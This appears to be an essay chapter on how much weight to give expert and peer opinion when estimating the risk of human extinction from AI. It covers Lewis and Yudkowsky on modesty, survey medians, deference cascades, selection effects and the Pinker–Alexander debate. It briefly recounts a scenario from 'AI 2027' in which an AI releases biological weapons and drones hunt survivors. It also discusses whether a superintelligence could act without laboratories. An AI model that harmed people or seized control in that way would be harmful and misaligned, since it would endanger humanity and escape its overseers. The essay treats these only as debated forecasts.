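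## How much weight other people's opinions deserve

People who cannot test a forecast of extinction often ask what other informed people think. Gregory Lewis, a researcher on catastrophic biological risks, argued in his 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* that people should do this far more than they do. He claims that a person's own conviction should count for no more than that of one other equally able person. Lewis wants people to change what they believe, in addition to preparing for their own errors as the movement's founding texts on humility recommend.

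Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are equally good judges and have already heard each other's reasons. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, and over thousands of such disagreements, averaging the two estimates would produce smaller errors than always siding with Adam. Adam knows everything the outsider knows, so Lewis thinks Adam should say 60% too. Adam can't give extra weight to the leaf shapes that persuaded him, because his 80% already takes them into account.

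As the number of people grows beyond two, one's own view soon counts for very little. Lewis asks anyone who disagrees with a body of experts, "How are you better?" Finding a bias in the experts is not enough, because the critic may share it and may also lack their knowledge. Somebody who thinks they have a decisive new argument should publish it and see whether the experts change their views. If the experts hardly do, the argument was probably weaker than it looked.

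He admits that it can be hard to say who the experts are. In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would have doubted that vastly more powerful bombs were coming, while physicists on the Manhattan Project were building one. He also acknowledges that a community in which everybody deferred would never discover anything. He therefore suggests keeping two numbers, a credence "by my lights" and an all-things-considered credence, and usually telling others the first while acting on the second.

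### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Yudkowsky published a short book against this view, *Inadequate Equilibria*, in the same year. Its first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, is about when people should think they can do something unusually well. His answer depends on whether anyone gains by correcting the experts' mistakes. If a share is obviously too cheap, one clever investor can make money by buying it, so the mistake seldom lasts. But an outsider who knows better than a hospital's doctors can't earn millions by saving more patients, so medical mistakes can last a long time.

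He also thinks modesty fails as a general rule. Most people believe in God, so an atheist who averaged everyone's opinions would have to become fairly confident that God exists. Lewis mostly avoids this by counting only able and informed people, and he gives theism a 10% probability. But Lewis has to use his own judgement to decide who is informed, which is the sort of judgement modesty was supposed to replace.

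Yudkowsky's best example is a mistake of his own. He wanted to write a careful script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs (time or money already spent), while his colleague Anna Salamon wanted to improvise a session and see what happened. He spent about two months on the script, and it failed badly. He concluded that he should hesitate to disagree with her once each had heard the other out. Deferring to whoever had the better record would not have helped, because at the time his was more impressive.

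This is a sensible way to learn whom to trust, but it needs feedback. The script failed within months, and other people saw it fail. Nobody will get a result like that about extinction, so Yudkowsky's alternative to modesty has the least feedback to draw on for the question where he is most confident.

Yudkowsky suspects that modesty appeals to people partly because claiming to know better than their superiors feels like overreaching, and others punish them for it. If so, a norm of modesty would reward conformity whether or not the majority was right. He offers this diagnosis only after arguing that modesty is mistaken, because he considers it bad form to explain why people hold a belief before showing that it is false. Both sides of the AI dispute would argue better if they did the same.

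### A p(doom) far from the median

In the 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put p(doom) at 5%. Under strict modesty, someone at 90% would treat their own view as one opinion among more than a thousand and move to about 5%. If they treat the superforecasters in the XPT as the experts, they end up at 0.38%. If they count only the safety specialists who answered the February 2026 survey, they may end up much higher, though 90% was near the top even in that group. Strict modesty doesn't determine which group to defer to, but none of them supports 90%. The same reasoning applies to LeCun, whose figure is at least 500 times lower than the researchers' median.

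The person who estimates 90% can answer Lewis's question by saying that they have studied the danger for years and most researchers have not. But in AI Impacts' data, respondents who had thought more about the subject gave estimates that were at most somewhat higher. That might justify going a little above 5%, but not anywhere near 90%.

Yudkowsky's approach leaves more room to disagree with experts. Researchers could stay mistaken about the risk of extinction, because nobody can make money by correcting their estimates and many of their careers depend on AI going ahead. But nobody can make money by correcting the movement's estimates either. If experts are unreliable, that is a good reason to read the arguments oneself and to hold a wider range of probabilities. To justify an estimate of 90%, the arguments would then have to be strong enough without support from expert opinion.

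People usually cite a track record to support a claim to better judgement. Accuracy in the XPT had no clear relation to beliefs about long-run risks, so track records do not favour either side on this question. Lewis's argument is strongest in that situation. In the eight-week discussion of 2023, the worried group's median forecast was 25% and the sceptics' was 0.10%. If each side had treated the other as its equal, they would have met at 12.5% (the simple average) or 1.8% (the geometric mean of the odds). Instead, both stayed close to their original forecasts. Both groups were immodest in Lewis's sense, so criticism of the worried group's stubbornness applies to the sceptics too.

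Hinton is one of the few people in this dispute who have published both of Lewis's numbers. *The Problem* quotes him as suggesting a 10% risk over the next 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that he actually thinks the risk is more than 50%. Hinton has explained that the higher figure is his own impression and that he usually gives a lower one because other people think the danger is smaller. A reader who is counting opinions should use the higher figure, since the lower one already takes other people's opinions into account.

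### Ten opinions or one

The weight that agreement deserves depends on how people came to agree, which a count of their opinions doesn't show. Suppose a claim starts at odds of 1 to 99, or 1%. Ten people examine it independently, all find in its favour, and each judgement doubles the odds. The odds become 1,024 to 99, so the claim is 91% likely. If nine of the ten copied the first, the odds double only once, to 2 to 99, and the claim is about 2% likely. If the ten read the same few essays and count as about three independent judges, it is 7.5% likely.

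In *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, the philosopher Marc-Kevin Daoust defends modesty for groups such as juries, in which people with limited abilities cooperate. He draws on a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If eleven jurors are each right 60% of the time and judge independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time, but this falls to 60% if ten of them follow the eleventh.

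Deference can make a group's judgment less reliable by making its members' opinions less independent. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight one after another. Each person announced a mixture of their own observation and the average of the guesses so far. The more they relied on the crowd, the more slowly the average approached the truth. Without deference, the average of 100 guesses has a typical error a tenth the size of one person's. If everyone after the first bases 90% of their guess on the crowd's average, the error is still about two-thirds of one person's, because the early guesses keep influencing the later ones.

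Lewis knew about this danger, which is why he wanted people to report what they think by their own lights. But someone who says "my p(doom) is 20%" rarely explains how much of that estimate comes from other people's opinions.

Garfinkel worried about the same process in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He thought that "deference cascades", in which people defer to others who have themselves deferred, were making some members more frightened than the arguments warranted. He was most concerned about newcomers, who tend to defer to famous figures and may not know how much opinions vary. He feared the results would include anxiety, neglect of other risks, and a reputation for being cultish.

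Garfinkel's evidence was his own impression and some anecdotes. Estimates within the movement vary enormously, so people are not all copying one number. That doesn't rule out a cascade, because people who share a mistaken argument can all give estimates that are too high and still differ widely.

### How arguments find their audience

Even without copying, agreement can mislead if people have mostly looked for arguments on one side. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting team Samotsvety, puts the chance of doom at about 10% but objects to figures like 80%. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, he writes that a small and clever community has spent years producing arguments for catastrophe, and no comparable group has spent years looking for arguments against it.

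Suppose 1,000 able people hear the case for AI doom. Fifty find it convincing and go to work on it, and the rest do something else. A visitor to the field later meets fifty experts who all agree, and none of the 950 who were unconvinced. The visitor also finds that the fifty have a prepared answer to every common objection. Someone who had spent ten years on the sceptical case might have found better objections, but people who think a subject is nonsense rarely spend that long on it.

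Sempere quotes teammates who compare this with Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders of the faith greatly outnumber full-time opponents. They also note that defenders of evolution, which is true, built up similar collections of replies to creationists. How well a position is defended is therefore weak evidence about whether it is correct. Sempere acknowledges that other teammates disagreed with the argument and had counterpoints.

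He also noticed that advocates of AI doom say each newcomer has a different objection, which the advocate can answer in conversation. Suppose that each objection, even after it is answered, still lowers the odds of doom by a factor of 1.2. Twenty newcomers with one independent objection each will all leave nearly persuaded, even though their objections together lower the odds by a factor of about 38. Someone has to collect the objections and weigh them together, and that doesn't happen in a series of private conversations.

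Sempere's remaining evidence concerns social pressure. In his own circle, he felt he was supposed to accept Soares's dismissal of Carlsmith's method, when he wanted to give it some probability of being right. He observed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often raise their estimates. He also helped at a rationality camp for teenagers, which the Center for Applied Rationality ran until 2019. He thought that taking people out of their normal lives there made them too receptive to strange ideas of any kind. He quotes a co-founder who had left the center and described a partly hidden aim of "luring people into being scared about AI risk".

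This is one former insider's account. Sempere adds that the camp separated from the center after 2019 and tried to fix its problems, and that he may be arguing against a worldview nobody still holds. People who move to the Bay Area also meet more researchers who know the technology well, so the change in their estimates could reflect better information. Asking people for their p(doom) before they move or take a job in AI safety, and again two years later, would help distinguish persuasion from the tendency of worried people to apply.

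Sempere's scepticism also rested partly on giving only a 40% chance that advanced, power-seeking AI would arrive by 2070, an estimate that looks low given the progress since he wrote. His 10% chance of doom implies a risk of about 25% if such systems arrive, assuming that doom requires them. Raising the 40% while keeping the 25% would push his overall estimate of doom above 10%.

Money and friendship could push estimates in the same direction as selection does. Someone whose funders, colleagues and housemates all share one outlook may have to reconsider their job and their home if they decide that the risk is 0.1%. One Good Judgment superforecaster wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that small groups with a strong sense of superiority are not known for judging their central beliefs dispassionately. The forecaster also said that their own view of AI risk had been moving towards the rationalists',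 though it was still far below 50%. None of this measures how much funding or social life has changed anybody's estimate.

The philosopher David Thorstad, who put Carlsmith's risk at one in five million, thinks that effective altruists rely too heavily on blogs and forum posts, and that academic publishing would subject their ideas to more rigour and scrutiny. He also argues that supporters of the intelligence explosion, the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself, assume sustained fast growth on thin evidence.

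Defenders answer that people connected with effective altruism have published many peer-reviewed papers on catastrophic risk. A critic on the Forum replied that these papers generally take a probability of advanced AI from a survey or forecast, with no defense of it against specialists who disagree. If so, the papers aren't evidence of the scrutiny Thorstad wants. But peer review is slow, and METR's recent measurements of faster AI research, which are directly relevant to his doubts about an intelligence explosion, came out as reports rather than journal articles. His complaint is more damaging to claims about extinction than to claims about the pace of progress, because evidence about extinction is scarce and faster review wouldn't provide more of it.

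### Whether sceptics and outsiders are more independent

Selection affects the other side too. People who think AI will kill everyone may refuse to build it, which leaves AI research to those who are less worried. Industry money also supports scepticism about AI risk. Tyler Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes how, after Coxon's resignation, industry insiders and political groups spread the claim that AI safety was a bought influence campaign. Johnston sides with the people under attack but concedes that many well-funded groups promote concern about AI risk and deserve scepticism as well.

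Some critics go further and call the warnings a sales pitch or a plan to get rivals regulated out of business. Alexander has good evidence against this. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents wanted safety research to get more priority, and most respondents had no company affiliation. Company leaders had also given the same warnings before they had companies. This evidence refutes the idea that they invented the danger to sell products, but it doesn't answer Sempere, because a founder who was sincerely worried in 2012 may have learned the worry from the movement.

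Hinton's agreement should count for more than that of another LessWrong reader, because he helped invent the methods behind current AI, spent his career outside the movement and did not need its money or approval. But he became publicly alarmed in 2023, after the movement's arguments had been circulating for two decades, so his judgement was not wholly independent of them. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio, who is also worried, and LeCun, who is not. If Hinton's and Bengio's judgements each double the odds of a claim and LeCun's halves them, a claim that started at 1% ends at about 2%.

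Another reply is that the movement publishes and rewards criticism of itself. Lewis, for example, wrote his essay partly to tell effective altruists and rationalists that they were not modest enough. He posted it on LessWrong as Thrasymachus, and a moderator who had reservations about it explained them publicly and, after long thought, promoted it. The FTX Future Fund's essay prizes and the AI Futures Project's payments to its critics are further examples.

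Members also criticise their most admired writers by name. In the autumn of 2026 Alexander opposed SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), a strategy in which worried employees leave AI companies and warn the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, wrote that many of the post's arguments and much of its rhetoric were poor by Alexander's own standards. The two men do not seem to be following a leader, but because their disagreement is about what to do, it is no evidence that they reached their estimates of the danger independently.

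### Pinker, Alexander and Gowers

The exchange between Pinker and Alexander, which had a long history behind it, shows how each side treats outsiders' arguments. When Pinker debated AI with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2022, commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* were sorry that an author they admired did not seem to know the movement's core concepts. One wondered whether the movement had produced any good introduction that he was likely to have come across, a humbler response than assuming he hadn't tried.

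Pinker was harsher the following year, when he accused people worried about AI of a "bad epistemic habit" in a passage that the economist Tyler Cowen quoted in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). Pinker wrote that they begin with a couple of assumptions and then reason abstractly, adding one dubious assumption after another. This fairly describes how a long argument can go wrong, but to show that a particular argument has gone wrong, a critic must say which assumption is false.

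On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He said that such debates reduce a complicated issue to two sides, reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. He also said that bets should be about verifiable predictions. He apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's integrity, but repeated that most doom scenarios were "preposterous". He added that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

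Alexander agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, and said he had proposed one for other reasons, including the pleasure of watching Pinker squirm. But he quoted Pinker's first argument in full before replying to it. Pinker had argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit. He said that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

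Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that Pinker had doubted further improvement in 2019, 2022 and 2023. One of the disputed examples in 2022 was whether later models could add one trophy to two. Models that translate better also tend to be better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, much as human abilities are correlated. Alexander accepted that progress must level off eventually, but saw no reason to expect this to happen just below human ability.

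Alexander clearly has the stronger case on AI progress. Pinker's record is poor, and it was reasonable to bring it up. But Pinker's point about observation and experiment still holds, because a system can be much cleverer than people and still need laboratories, factories and time to get anything done. How far that would protect humanity is one of the main questions about extinction, and we can't answer it by listing wrong forecasts about language models.

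Pinker opened his reply of 23 November with the most lurid paragraph in *AI 2027*, in which an AI releases biological weapons and drones hunt down the survivors. He noted that 2027 was six weeks away. He also mentioned that the forecasters' median dates were later, which many of their critics leave out. But opening with the most dramatic scenario invites readers to laugh at it before they have read the argument, which doesn't depend on drones. Robbins, who scored the exchange as a satire, observed that both men think AI is dangerous, both want regulation and neither wants a ban. Their hostility is out of proportion to their disagreement.

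In his October essay, Gowers says that he had avoided thinking about extinction by AI, partly because he feared what it would oblige him to do. He wondered whether, if he came to believe in a 30% risk within five years, he could look his baby grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. He changed his mind partly because he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought about the matter much less than they had.

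He treated their disagreement as a reason to read, rather than adopting their estimates. That is a sensible use of other people's opinions, though it doesn't settle how far to defer to them. He had expected little from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, partly because of its reviews, but he finished it within 24 hours and thought it was better than expected. He still says he is far too uncertain to persuade anybody of a particular position.

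Gowers thinks of the dispute in layers. The first contains the objections that occur to everyone, the second contains the standard replies, and so on. He now places his own earlier objections in the first layer. He put some of them to Yudkowsky in a three-hour conversation that was recorded in January 2025 but never published, and he guesses that Yudkowsky found them uninteresting. He advises anyone who rejects the risk for a first-layer reason to find the reply and answer it.

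That is good advice, but Sempere's argument limits how far it applies. A doctrine can have many layers of replies either because it is true or because its defenders have had a lot of practice. Gowers also admits that he can't easily separate his own ideas from what he has read, and that even his own are probably standard. If he eventually concludes that the risk is high, his opinion will be worth having because he is a careful outsider. But much of it will have come from one book, so it should not count as a fully independent judgement.

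### Whether the movement keeps its own standard

The claim that the movement is not humble combines several accusations, and some could be true while others are false. The weakest is that its members never risk being proved wrong. Alexander, Lifland, Kokotajlo and others have published forecasts, scored them and reported bad results, and few of their critics have done as much. Pinker has no comparable scorecard of his own, though Alexander assembled one for him. However, only a minority of the movement keeps score, and most of the forecasts they score are not about catastrophe.

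The accusation that members never change their minds is also mostly false. Dalrymple cut his estimate of extinction risk sharply, and the AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions. A stronger criticism is that people retract dates and technical worries much more readily than the view that superintelligence would be deadly by default. Some of that reluctance is reasonable, since little evidence about that view has arrived. But people should not be more confident in an untested central belief than in beliefs that have failed some tests.

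The way the movement weighs outside opinion is harder to defend. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, who has about ten publications related to AI, gave LessWrong an A for the quality of its thinking and academia an A minus. He was answering a critic who had given LessWrong an F. These grades aren't evidence of quality, but someone who sincerely rates a web forum above academia will not give much weight to what academics think. The social pressure Sempere describes and Garfinkel's anecdotes suggest the same weakness, though they can't show how common it is.

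Whether this is hypocrisy depends on the person. Yudkowsky has argued at book length against deferring to a consensus, so he is being consistent when he ignores the median forecast. He may be overconfident, but that doesn't make him a hypocrite. Someone who praises Lewis's essay and then gives a p(doom) of 90% without explaining why the experts are wrong, however, fails to meet their own standard.

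The movement treats its opponents inconsistently. Its members give long, careful answers to critics who write in their style, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did with titotal. Pinker also got a careful answer, but it included insults. He and other critics have been no more consistent, so the movement's inconsistency is a poor reason to prefer their conclusions, though it does count against a community that claims to have trained itself to do better.

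Yudkowsky's own test, the most demanding, is what people do in anticipation of their errors. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) applies something like it to Alexander, a hero of his since his teens. Buterin marks his post "medium confidence" and thinks anyone more confident than that about where AI is going is "totally crazy". Alexander wants to keep open a "plan C", in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, then use their lead to make it safer before less careful rivals catch up.

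Buterin objects that Plan C is functionally the same as the plan of people who simply want their own side to win. Both assume that powerful AI is dangerous and that "we are the good guys". Plan C has no obvious fail-safe in case the careful companies are wrong about themselves. Outside inspectors with the power to stop those companies would provide one.
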